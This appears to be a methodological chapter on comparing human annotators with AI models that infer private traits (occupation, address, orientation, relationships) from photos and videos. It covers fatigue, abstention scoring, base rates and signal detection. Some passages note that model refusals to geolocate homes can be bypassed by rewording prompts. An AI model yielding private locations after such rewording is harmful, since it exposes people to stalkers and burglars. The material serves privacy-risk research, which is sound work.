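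Question order also matters in surveys. Roberts, Eva and colleagues found in *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length* that data quality was lower for questions asked later in an interview.

Accuracy seems most likely to decline when the work is monotonous and people can't choose their own pace or stopping point. Annotators who judge hidden traits see varied material, but they usually have to finish a fixed number of items before they get paid. None of these studies tested trait inference, so researchers need to run a pilot with the items in random order and plot accuracy against position in the session.

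### How a fixed order creates false difficulty

Suppose a test has 40 equally difficult photos in four groups of ten. Rested annotators get 70% right, but their accuracy falls to 65%, then 55%, then 50% as the session goes on. The model scores 65% on every group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, everyone starting with A and ending with D | 70% | 65% | 55% | 50% | 60% |
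| People, each in a different random order | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| People, ten photos each while rested | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

With the fixed order, fatigue makes group D look much harder for people than group A. It also explains the model's 15-point lead on group D, which could be mistaken for evidence that those photos contain clues only a model can find. If the last questions were all about income, fatigue would make income look like the trait people are worst at inferring.

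Randomizing the order of items removes the false pattern but doesn't restore the accuracy people lose to fatigue. The model therefore still leads by five points on average, whereas people lead by five points when sessions are short.

Researchers should choose a session length that suits the threat they are studying. A company that pays staff to profile strangers all day gets answers from tired people, and a model could beat those answers without being better than a rested person. A stalker who studies one family's photos isn't working through a list of 40 items, so a rested baseline fits that case better. Researchers should also report accuracy by an item's position in the session.

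Breast screening shows why item order matters when several people judge the same items. The protocol for the English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, notes that both specialists normally examined a batch in the same order, so if their attention lapsed towards the end, it would affect the same women. The trial therefore gave them different orders. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, this had no effect in short sessions, as one would expect if attention didn't lapse in them.

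A fixed order also lets each item influence every annotator's judgement of the next in the same way. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found that people rated a machine translation lower after a bad translation than after a good one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation, and still 0.12 when 15 workers' ratings were averaged, because all 15 had seen the same order. In a trait study, a modest flat might look poorer after a villa, and a majority vote wouldn't correct this if every annotator had just seen the villa.

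### Remedies and their costs

Software can easily give each annotator a separate random order. Questions about the same video should stay together so that annotators don't have to rewatch it for each one. Random ordering makes the answers to each item slightly more varied, because some annotators are rested when they reach it and others are tired.

Even when items appear in random order, drift in annotators' judgments can distort a comparison with a model. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a figure of speech in research papers. One of them labelled 5.6% of the examples from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Random order spreads such drift about equally across groups of items, so comparisons between groups remain fairly safe. Absolute rates, including human baselines, are more exposed,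 because the model has no matching drift to cancel the annotators' drift.

Short sessions reduce fatigue but require more people, each of whom has to read the instructions. Suppose the instructions in the worked allocation take ten minutes. If 64 people each judge 15 videos, each session lasts 55 minutes, and the study uses about 59 paid hours. If each person judges five videos, each session lasts 25 minutes, but the study needs 192 people and 80 paid hours. The researchers also learn less about each person's accuracy.

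Breaks use paid time, and Alenezi and colleagues' result suggests that five minutes may not be enough. Breaks can also shift annotators' standards. After a break, the specialists in the English trial went back to recalling more women. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues had already found, in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), that the recall rate was higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Starting each session with a few unscored items could keep some of this shift out of the scored results.

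Repeated items show whether an annotator is consistent. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice and kept their label on 61 and 67 of them, respectively. Each repeat takes the place of a new item, though, and a consistent annotator may be consistently wrong. People may also remember a distinctive living room and repeat their earlier answer. Only the first answer should count towards the human score, because by the second the annotator has already seen the item.

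Attention checks are items that anyone paying attention will get right, such as "Is there a dog in this video?" after a video about a dog. They also take up time. In the translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analysed, 30 of every 100 items were quality controls, including repeats and deliberately damaged translations. In their image experiment, Kang and colleagues used only eight checks in a session of 240 items. Of the 100 online participants they included, 84 passed all eight and none failed more than two.

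### Excluding annotators

Participants who click at random lower the human score, and their answers don't show what people can infer. Researchers can reasonably exclude them, but must set the rule before anyone sees the scores. The rule could ignore accuracy on the scored items and exclude people who fail more than two of eight attention checks, finish faster than anyone could watch the videos, or leave most of the session undone.

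Suppose ten annotators answer 20 items each, and each has a 50% chance of getting any item right. By luck, they score 35%, 40%, 45%, 45%, 50%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60% and 65%. Their average is 50%, which matches their true ability. The researchers then conclude that the three lowest scorers weren't trying and remove them, which raises the average to 54.3%. A model that scored 52% was two points ahead of the full group but is about two points behind the remaining seven. Those seven would still be expected to average 50% on new items, because their ability hasn't changed.

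If annotators do differ in skill, removing the weakest also raises the average because the remaining annotators are better at the task than the population the baseline is supposed to describe.

Researchers could instead screen people on early items and score only the later ones, which avoids rewarding luck. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. But each task contained at least five separate answers, often many more, and most workers were right about 90% of the time. A score on five single items would be less precise, with a standard error of 22 percentage points for a person who has a 50% chance of getting each one right.

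The weakest annotators may also quit on their own. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied the minimum quality they would accept. Workers below the threshold tended to leave, while those above it kept working at their usual quality. A trait study that pays only for completed sessions may lose struggling annotators in the same way. Researchers should report how many people quit and how accurate they were before quitting, and publish the human score both with and without the people they excluded.

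## Allowing people and models to answer "unknown"

In most studies of hidden traits, people and models are allowed to answer "unknown" instead of guessing. Models often do so for more than half of the items, while people almost never do. How a study scores "unknown" can therefore determine whether people or models do better.

### Four things recorded as "unknown"

| Reason for the missing answer | Example | How to recognise it |
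|---|---|---|
| The media contain no evidence | A close-up of a bowl of noodles, with a question about marital status | Labellers who know the true answer find no clue |
| Low confidence | A model puts "teacher" at 40% and "nurse" at 30%, then answers "unknown" | Forced guesses are right more often than chance |
| Refusal on policy grounds | A model replies that it doesn't locate private homes | The reply cites a rule, and a reworded request may get an answer |
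| Failed or unreadable response | A reply breaks off before the answer, or an annotator's browser crashes | The raw reply shows the fault, and a second attempt often works |

The reasons for an "unknown" answer have different consequences for privacy. If the media contain no evidence of a trait, no viewer can infer it from them. A person or model with low confidence may answer "unknown" despite having a fairly good guess. A failed response gives no evidence about the risk. A model's refusal protects the owner only from people who use that model and don't find a way around the refusal. People can refuse too, for example because they feel uncomfortable guessing a stranger's income.

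Studies often don't separate the different reasons for lacking a usable answer. In DoxBench, Luo and colleagues counted a response only if it gave an address in the required format, so refusals and badly formatted answers fall into the same category. In the everyday-video study, Zhang and colleagues had models give a reason for each "unknown". Researchers could use these reasons to sort the responses, but the results table gives only the total for each trait.

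In GeoGuesser Bench, Mao and colleagues distinguished between the reasons models gave no answer. On 80 locations that the researchers had selected themselves, GPT-5.2 declined to answer for 57, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no answer for 62 because it used up its 40 steps without committing to a location. Some cases were still unclear. One Qwen model's reply of "I do not know" looked like caution, but it came from the model's mistaken belief that its tools did not let it analyse images.

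Researchers should retry failed responses before scoring them. If a response still fails, they can count it as an error, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does with empty and cut-off replies. Otherwise, failed responses to hard items could raise a model's accuracy on the items it answers.

### Coverage and the two accuracies

Suppose a test has *N* items. A participant answers *A* of them and gets *R* right. Then:

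- coverage = *A* / *N*
- accuracy on answered items = *R* / *A*
- accuracy on all items = *R* / *N* = coverage × accuracy on answered items.

The last formula converts a published score from one kind of accuracy to the other if the study also reports how often participants answered "unknown".

Accuracy on answered items rewards abstaining, because a participant can get 100% by answering one very easy item and abstaining on the rest. Accuracy on all items rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "unknown" and a guess might be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this is true of AI tests in general when they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Abstaining is then never the best choice, however unsure the participant is.

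### The everyday-video results recalculated

The model accuracies published in the everyday-video study cover only answered items. On occupation, Gemini 2.5 Pro with sampled frames scored 68.29% but answered "unknown" 56.84% of the time. Counting "unknown" as wrong, its accuracy on all items was 0.4316 × 68.29% = 29.5%. People never abstained on occupation and scored 29.88%, so the model's 38-point lead on answered items disappears and the two perform about the same on all items.

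The next table repeats this calculation for four traits, using the highest model accuracy for each in the study's results table. All figures are percentages.

| Trait | People | Model | Model, answered items | Model's coverage | Model, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 29.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled frames | 68.3 | 43.2 | 29.5 |
| Age | 55.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled frames | 72.8 | 65.9 | 48.0 |
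| Marital status | 47.6 | qwen2.5-vl-72b, full video | 88.3 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Education | 38.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full video | 57.2 | 71.3 | 40.8 |

People now lead on age by about 8 points and on marital status by 38, while Claude keeps a lead of about 3 points on education. (The marital status figure needs some caution, because the results table lists the same seven "unknown" rates for a second model, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.)

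The model that is most accurate on the items it answers is not always the most accurate on all items. The less cautious qwen-vl-plus answered 92% of the occupation items and got 31.9% of all items right, two percentage points more than people. On income it got 25.0% right, compared with 22.8% for people. Models beat people in 52 of 91 comparisons when only answered items are counted, but in five when all items are counted.

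Zhang and colleagues also report some higher accuracies in their text that are not in the results table, such as 76.86% for gpt-4o-mini on occupation. That model answered "unknown" 96.50% of the time, so it was right on about 2.7% of all items.

### Why counting "unknown" as wrong is also unfair

Accuracy on all items counts every "unknown" from a model as a wrong answer. People guessed on the same kind of item and got credit when they happened to be right. A model that had guessed as freely would also have been right on some of those items.

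Without the missing guesses, researchers can still calculate the range in which the model's score would lie. If every missing guess were wrong, the score would equal the accuracy on all items, which is the lower bound. If every missing guess were right, the score would be the upper bound, which is the lower bound plus the share of "unknown" answers. In between is the score the model could expect from picking at random among the *k* answer options:

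score after chance guessing = accuracy on all items + (1 − coverage) / *k*

| Trait | Options | People (%) | Model's lower bound (%) | Model after chance guessing (%) | Model's upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 22 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 32.1 | 86.3 |
| Age | 6 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 53.7 | 82.1 |
| Marital status | 4 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 31.6 | 98.8 |
| Education | 5 | 38.0 | 40.8 | 46.5 | 69.5 |

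Education is the only trait on which the model leads regardless of what its missing guesses would have been. On the other three, the human score falls between the model's lower and upper bounds, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether people or the model did better. The bounds for marital status are almost 90 points apart.

Chance guessing is a conservative assumption, because a model could instead guess the most common answer. About 52% of the videos came from owners who were single. If that share also holds for the items on which qwen2.5-vl-72b abstained, the model would have scored about 55% on marital status by answering "single" whenever it was unsure, which is more than people scored.

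When both people and a model answer "unknown" on some items, the scores they would have gotten by guessing are known only within a range. On location, people answered "unknown" 32.72% of the time, so their score would have been between 20.9% and 53.7%. The score of qwen-vl-max with the full video would have been between 27.7% and 53.4%. The model leads if "unknown" counts as wrong, but either could have scored higher if both had been made to guess.

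### Two cases from photo geolocation

In DoxBench, GPT-4o gave a usable address for 12.95% of the photos, while the crowd workers gave one for 99.10%. Both placed about 6% of all photos within 564 metres of the true location (6.03% for GPT-4o and 6.01% for the workers). Among the photos each answered, GPT-4o was within that distance about 47% of the time and the workers about 6% of the time.

Luo and colleagues also retested GPT-4o on the photos it had left unanswered, using a prompt that told it to reason about visual clues first. It then answered 73.8% of them and placed 11.6% within 564 metres. Counting its first answers too, GPT-4o placed about 16% of all photos within that distance, more than twice the workers' share. The new prompt may have improved GPT-4o's reasoning as well as making it more likely to answer, but many of the missing answers clearly weren't due to a lack of evidence.

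Abstention had a similar effect in GeoGuesser Bench. On the 80 locations mentioned above, GPT-5.4 always answered, and two other models usually abstained.

| Model | Locations answered, out of 80 | Average score on those answered | Average score on all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 4,221 | 4,221 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28 | 4,419 | 1,547 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 4,324 | 1,243 |

Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easier locations, so their higher averages don't show that they are better at geolocation. Abstaining was a poor strategy because even a guess on the wrong continent earns a few points. The prompt described this scoring rule, although it also allowed "I do not know".

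The same problem affects the comparison with the world championship finalists. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, and no model matched that average over all 42 rounds. If only answered rounds counted, six of the 23 models would have beaten it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 4,987 points but answered only five rounds. Mao and colleagues use scores on answered locations only as a diagnostic, because each model answers a different set. To compare these scores with people's, researchers would need the finalists' scores on the same rounds.

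### What DoxBench's combined measure hides

Luo and colleagues combine coverage and accuracy in a measure called GLARE (Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate). It estimates, in bits, how much a system's responses narrow down where a photo was taken. Each bit halves the area an attacker has to search.

The calculation assumes that the photo could have come from anywhere on the Earth's land, which covers about 148 million km². An answer reduces this to a circle with an area of π × median error × mean error. The number of halvings needed to get from the first area to the second is the information in one answer. GLARE multiplies this number by coverage and adds a term, *H*, for the information in whether the system answers at all:

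GLARE = 100 × [*H* + coverage × log₂(148,000,000 / (π × median error × mean error))]

*H* is 0 if a system always answers and reaches its maximum of 1 if it answers half the time. The factor of 100 only makes the numbers easier to compare.

| | Coverage | Median error | Mean error | Search area after an answer | Bits per answer | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 99.10% | 37.22 km | 140.08 km | 16,380 km² | 13.1 | 1,310 |
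| GPT-4o | 12.95% | 0.40 km | 2.01 km | 2.5 km² | 25.8 | 390 |

By this measure, the workers pose more than three times the threat that GPT-4o does, although both placed the same share of photos within 564 metres. OpenAI's o4-mini placed 12.05% of photos within that distance, twice the workers' share, but its GLARE (1,106) is lower than theirs because it answered only 54% of the time.

Two systems can get the same GLARE score but pose very different risks. A system that always answers and is always 76 km off scores 1,300, as does one that answers half of the time and is always 1.7 km off. The first can find the right part of a state, but the second can find the right neighbourhood for half of the photos, which is far more useful to a stalker.

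GLARE's term for whether a system answers at all, *H*, can also add points when that decision reveals nothing about the location. Luo and colleagues derive *H* as the most that the decision could reveal, so GLARE would still add as many as 100 points for a system that refused at random.

GLARE also affects the study's comparison with people. The researchers report that reasoning models averaged 1,419, above the workers' 1,310, but this average excludes Anthropic's Claude models because they answered so rarely. Including the two Claude reasoning models lowers the average to 1,098, below the workers'. Both averages are correct, but readers need separate figures for coverage and accuracy to see that the first leaves out models that rarely answer.

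### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

When accuracy is calculated over all items, a wrong answer scores the same as "unknown". Penalizing wrong answers makes it worthwhile for participants to abstain when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty in the instructions, as some school and university entrance exams do. Under its scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1.

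Suppose a participant thinks an answer has probability *p* of being correct. The expected score for giving it is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining if the expected score from answering is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A participant should therefore answer only if their confidence exceeds *t*.

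With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. Someone who is 80% sure should answer, because their expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If they are only 60% sure, it falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and they should abstain. With *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so guessing is always worthwhile.

The same rule can take other forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" and −*t* for a wrong answer, which is the original scale multiplied by (1 − *t*). Adding *t* to each score gives 1, *t* and 0, so nobody loses points and "unknown" earns a reward. All three versions have the same threshold, though people may respond differently to a loss than to a missed reward.

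### Do models follow the rule?

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized may not make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models responded far more to the prompt's wording than to the stakes. It tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

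Without the extra line, a model's decisions were also inconsistent on up to 40% of the questions, in ways that no participant following the rule would produce, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, but the threshold still barely affected whether they gave it.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Researchers are also training models to follow stated thresholds, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

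Moon's results mean that a model's coverage may depend on a single line of the prompt. If the prompt mentions "unknown" prominently but the human annotators' form shows it as a small link under the answer options, the model's coverage and the annotators' coverage aren't comparable. Researchers should test several wordings and report coverage for each.

### Why people rarely choose "unknown"

The annotators in the everyday-video study never chose "unknown" for six of the seven traits, even though they were wrong about occupation 70% of the time.

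Annotators may have rarely answered "unknown" partly because they received a fixed sum, so wrong answers didn't reduce their pay. Annotators may also feel that they are paid to give answers and that too many "unknowns" would look lazy. Listed options also make guessing easy, which may be why they abstained only on location, the one free-text question. Overconfidence could also have contributed, since people's stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

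Researchers can make abstention more acceptable by telling annotators that some videos contain no evidence of the trait, that "unknown" is sometimes the best answer, and how sure they should be before giving any other answer. They can also include a practice item with no evidence. If annotators have to explain their answers, "unknown" should require an explanation of similar length, because otherwise annotators can use it to finish early.

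Annotators' pay can match the threshold in the scoring rule. For *t* = 0.5, annotators could start with a $5 bonus, gain 10 cents for each correct answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one. An annotator who thinks an answer is 40% likely to be right would then lose 2 cents on average by giving it. A bonus for correct answers with no deduction for wrong ones encourages people to guess every time.

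Many people dislike losing money, so penalties for wrong answers might make them abstain even when they are 60% sure. The human score would then partly measure their attitude to risk. A reward for "unknown" avoids losses, but a careless annotator could collect it on every item without looking at the media. The attention checks therefore need to include easy items on which "unknown" counts as a failure.

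### Collecting guesses and confidence ratings

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking for a best guess after each "unknown" and recording it separately. The first response shows what the participant would volunteer, and the second shows how much they could infer. People and models should get the same follow-up question. If a model still refuses to guess, the refusal is probably due to policy, and the researchers should report it that way.

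They should also ask how likely each answer is to be correct, including the forced guesses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a ten-step scale that would suit people too. It runs from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each model received the question again with its earlier answer, then rated that answer.

A confidence rating should always refer to a named answer. In the everyday-video study, the solved example in the prompt gave the owner's location as "unknown" with 80.2% confidence. That figure presumably means the video was unlikely to contain enough evidence, so it can't be compared with 80% confidence that the owner lives in Chengdu.

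With these ratings, researchers can compare people and models at equal coverage. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 items and gets 28 right, or 70%, while an annotator answers all 100 and gets 45 right. The model's accuracy is 25 points higher, but it answered only the items on which it was most confident. If 26 of the annotator's 40 most confident answers are correct, the annotator scores 65% at the same coverage, and the gap is 5 points.

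Researchers could instead score the annotator on the same 40 items that the model answered. This keeps the difficulty equal but favours the model, because the model was confident about those items and the annotator may have been surer about others. Both versions are worth reporting, along with the accuracy on all 100 items.

Equal coverage doesn't always help people. In the everyday-video study, people's confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.092 on occupation and 0.034 on gender). Keeping only their most confident 43% of occupation answers, to match Gemini's coverage, would have raised their accuracy only from 30% to roughly 34%. (This estimate assumes that accuracy rises steadily with confidence and that the ratings follow a bell curve.) Gemini scored 68% at that coverage. Although people and Gemini tied on all items, Gemini was apparently better at identifying which of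 its answers were reliable.

Models' confidence ratings are not dependable either. For gender, Gemini's confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.626 on sampled frames but at −0.036 on full videos. Researchers can correct ratings that are consistently too high or too low using items with known answers. If a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, they treat its 90% as 60%. They can then apply the threshold themselves instead of relying on the model to follow it. However, Moon found that a correction based on one set of trivia questions worked poorly on another, so these items should come from the same kind of media as the test, but from different owners.

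### Forced choice or abstention

Forced choice separates what participants can infer from how cautious they are, because everyone answers the same items and nobody gains by skipping the hard ones. It also captures partial knowledge. People's answers on occupation were right 30% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random guesses among 22 options. If cautious annotators had withheld those answers, the human baseline would have looked weaker than it was.

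Forcing people and models to answer every question produces guesses about media that contain no evidence of the trait. These guesses add noise and pull the scores of people and models closer together. Forced choice also represents many attacks poorly, because a real attacker doesn't have to act on every guess. A burglar who goes to the wrong address runs a risk for nothing, and a fraudster who names the wrong employer alerts the victim. Both would prefer a model that answers one time in ten and is nearly always right when it does over a person who always answers and is right half the time.

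The next table shows how much this matters in the everyday-video results. It gives the score per 100 items for the same four pairs as before, first without a penalty and then with 1 point lost for each wrong answer (*t* = 0.5).

| Trait | People, no penalty | Model, no penalty | People, 1-point penalty | Model, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 29.9 | 29.5 | −40.2 | 15.8 |
| Age | 55.7 | 48.0 | 11.4 | 30.1 |
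| Marital status | 47.6 | 9.2 | −4.9 | 8.0 |
| Education | 38.0 | 40.8 | −24.0 | 10.3 |

With the penalty, the model leads on all four traits, so its answers were worth more than the annotators' to an intruder who loses as much from a wrong guess as they gain from a right one. This doesn't show that people are worse at the task, because nobody told the annotators about a penalty. If they had known, they could have answered "unknown" more often and avoided some of the losses.

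By contrast, showing the wrong advertisement costs an advertiser almost nothing, so any guess that beats the base rate is useful. A low threshold for answering, or a forced choice, is therefore more realistic.

Forced choice is therefore the better basis for a claim about who can infer more from the same media. For a claim about risk, researchers should allow abstention and set *t* according to how bad a wrong guess would be for the intruder they have in mind. They can support both claims by collecting a best guess and a confidence rating for every item, then applying any threshold afterwards. If they record only "unknown" when someone abstains, they can't recover the missing guess.

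## Which number stands for human performance

A study with 60 annotators produces 60 human scores, but researchers usually report only one figure. It may be the average score, the majority vote's accuracy or the best annotator's score, and researchers can count correct answers in several ways. These choices can determine whether the model outscores people.

### Chance, base rates and balanced accuracy

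To interpret a score, readers need to know what someone could score without looking at the media. Random guessing among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time. Always guessing the most common value usually does better, and it would have beaten people on marital status in the everyday-video study.

Suppose that of 100 owners, 70 are employees, 20 are students and 10 are retired. The table shows how many in each group a person, a model and a fixed answer get right.

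| | Employees (of 70) | Students (of 20) | Retired (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 42 | 12 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| Model | 49 | 10 | 3 | 62% | 50% |
| Always "employee" | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 33% |

The fixed answer has higher ordinary accuracy than both the person and the model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each true value, so the model's is (70% + 50% + 30%) / 3 = 50%. If there are *k* possible values, a fixed answer always has a balanced accuracy of 1/*k*, whatever the base rates. By balanced accuracy, the person moves from last place to first.

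Balanced accuracy gives rare values a lot of influence. If only ten owners are retired, one more correct answer about a retired person raises the score by 3.3 points, compared with 0.5 points for an employee. Researchers should therefore report how many owners have each value.

A high balanced accuracy can also hide a large number of false alarms. In their test on Flickr photos, Hrynenko and colleagues found that balanced accuracy was above 0.75 for most privacy attributes and models, yet the models often reported attributes that the human labels did not include. To see how both can happen, suppose 80 of 8,000 photos show a signature, and a model is right about 80% of the photos with one and 80% of those without. It finds 64 signatures but also reports one in 1,584 photos that have none. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but only 4% of its "present" answers are correct. (In the Flickr test, some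 apparent false alarms were attributes that the labeller had missed.)

### What a test with equal classes leaves out

Many studies use equal numbers of people with and without a trait. A fixed answer then scores 50%, and ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Such a test measures how well someone can tell the two groups apart. An intruder, however, meets the groups in their real proportions and wants to know how often a positive answer is right. That depends on three quantities:

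- *p*, the base rate of the trait
- *H*, the hit rate, which is the share of people with the trait whom the viewer identifies correctly
- *F*, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of people without the trait whom the viewer wrongly says have it.

The share of positive answers that are right is *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, applied this formula to studies of guessing sexual orientation from faces. They assumed that 4% of people are gay and that a viewer correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. The formula gives 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.096) = 27%, so nearly three in four people the viewer labels gay are straight. Even a viewer who recognised every gay person would have to mislabel fewer than about 4% of straight people for most of the "gay" labels to be correct.

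In one experiment that Gelman and colleagues discuss, 24 students judged 400 faces, half of which belonged to gay people, and were right 60% of the time. If the students were equally accurate on both groups, only 6% of the people they labelled gay in the general population would be gay, compared with 4% of people picked at random. Gelman and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with gay people in 4% of the photos and letting viewers answer that they are unsure. They also warn that people on a dating site may deliberately signal their orientation, so results from such photos may not apply to photos taken for other purposes.

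A later study of political orientation, Kosinski's *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), used a score that doesn't depend on base rates. It drew on profile photos of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative face from the largest sample, the algorithm correctly identified which was which in 72% of pairs. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users because they had called themselves centrist, chosen another label or said they didn't know, but anyone using the algorithm on the site's users would encounter these people too.

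The article compares the algorithm's 72% accuracy with 55% for humans. But the 55% comes from an earlier review of research on people's judgements, and no human annotators saw the photos that the algorithm judged. Part of the 17-point gap may therefore come from differences between the sets of photos.

Today's commercial models often refuse such questions. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed 150 AI-generated faces to one model from Google and one from OpenAI. Both consistently refused to say whether the person in a single photo was gay or straight, and they refused about nine times in ten when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. An accuracy score for the remaining tenth would be a poor measure of the models' ability. The models may still associate appearance with sexual orientation, because both often agreed to edit a face to make it "look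 gay" or "look straight". Separate classifiers distinguished the two kinds of edited image 83% to 88% of the time.

### Discrimination and response bias

A person with 70% accuracy may recognise both groups equally well or lean heavily towards one answer. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the groups apart (discrimination) from the tendency to favour one answer (response bias).

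Suppose viewers have to say whether two people in a clip are friends or strangers. Each clip leaves a viewer with a stronger or weaker impression of familiarity, and the viewer answers "familiar" if the impression is above some cut-off. The theory's standard version assumes that the impressions from each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the centres is the criterion, *c*:

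*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of familiar pairs the viewer calls familiar, and *F* is the share of strangers the viewer calls familiar. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) = 0 because half the area under the curve lies below the centre, and z(0.84) is about 1.

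If *d*′ is 0, the viewer can't tell the groups apart. A positive *c* means the viewer leans towards "stranger", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "familiar". Changing the base rate alone affects neither measure, although viewers who know the base rate may move their cut-off.

These measures also make different test formats comparable. For a choice between two faces, *d*′ is √2 × z(share correct), so Kosinski's 72% corresponds to a *d*′ of 0.82. An unbiased viewer with that *d*′ would be right about 66% of the time when judging single faces, half of them liberals and half conservatives. Comparing an algorithm's score on pairs with people's score on single faces would therefore favor the algorithm by about six percentage points because of the format alone.

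### How people and models differ in FriendBench

FriendBench tests the ability to tell whether two people already know each other, which is a fact about their relationship rather than about either person. Girard and colleagues took 20-second clips of 96 pairs from an existing collection of recorded conversations. Half of the pairs had met before. All of them were playing the same ice-breaker game, discussing a choice such as being able to fly or being invisible, so the topic did not reveal which pairs had met. The researchers also balanced the two groups by recording site and by whether the speakers were of the same gender.

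Separate groups of annotators from the United States read a transcript (94 people), heard the audio (94) or watched the video with sound (92). Each annotator judged one of six blocks of 32 pairs. Every pair appeared in two blocks, so 25 to 35 annotators judged it in each medium.

The 26 models came from seven companies. This total counts a model again if it was tested in another medium or with another reasoning setting. Nine judged text, 12 audio and five video. They received nearly the same instructions as people and were asked to judge all 96 pairs, though three audio models declined to answer for many of them.

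| Accuracy | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The best model scored higher than the average annotator in every medium but lower than the majority vote on video. A paired test showed no reliable difference between the best model and the majority vote in any medium. In text, neither people nor the best model did reliably better than guessing.

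The best video model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, correctly classified 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the familiar pairs. The majority vote was right for 74.5% of the strangers and 70.2% of the familiar pairs. With familiar pairs as the group to detect, Gemini's *H* is 0.417 and its *F* is 1 − 0.917 = 0.083. Its *d*′ is therefore −0.21 − (−1.38) = 1.17, and its *c* is −½(−0.21 − 1.38) = 0.80.

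| Video | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 0.587 | 0.368 | 0.22 | −0.34 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Majority vote | 0.702 | 0.255 | 0.53 | −0.66 | 1.19 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.417 | 0.083 | −0.21 | −1.38 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

(The published values are slightly different, at 1.16 and 0.06 for the majority vote and 1.12 and 0.77 for Gemini. Girard and colleagues used a small correction that avoids infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%.)

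Gemini distinguished familiar pairs from strangers about as well as the majority vote did, and twice as well as the average annotator. It was less accurate than the majority vote because it labeled so many familiar pairs as strangers. With the same *d*′ and no bias, it would have been right about 72% of the time, matching the majority vote.

Accuracy alone can hide far more extreme biases. In the audio test, Mistral's Voxtral Mini called every pair familiar and scored exactly 50%.

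Neither people nor models were told that half of the pairs were familiar. Guessing "stranger" more often could make sense if most pairs in the world were strangers, but Girard and colleagues doubt that the models had learned such a base rate, because the size and even the direction of the bias varied so much between models.

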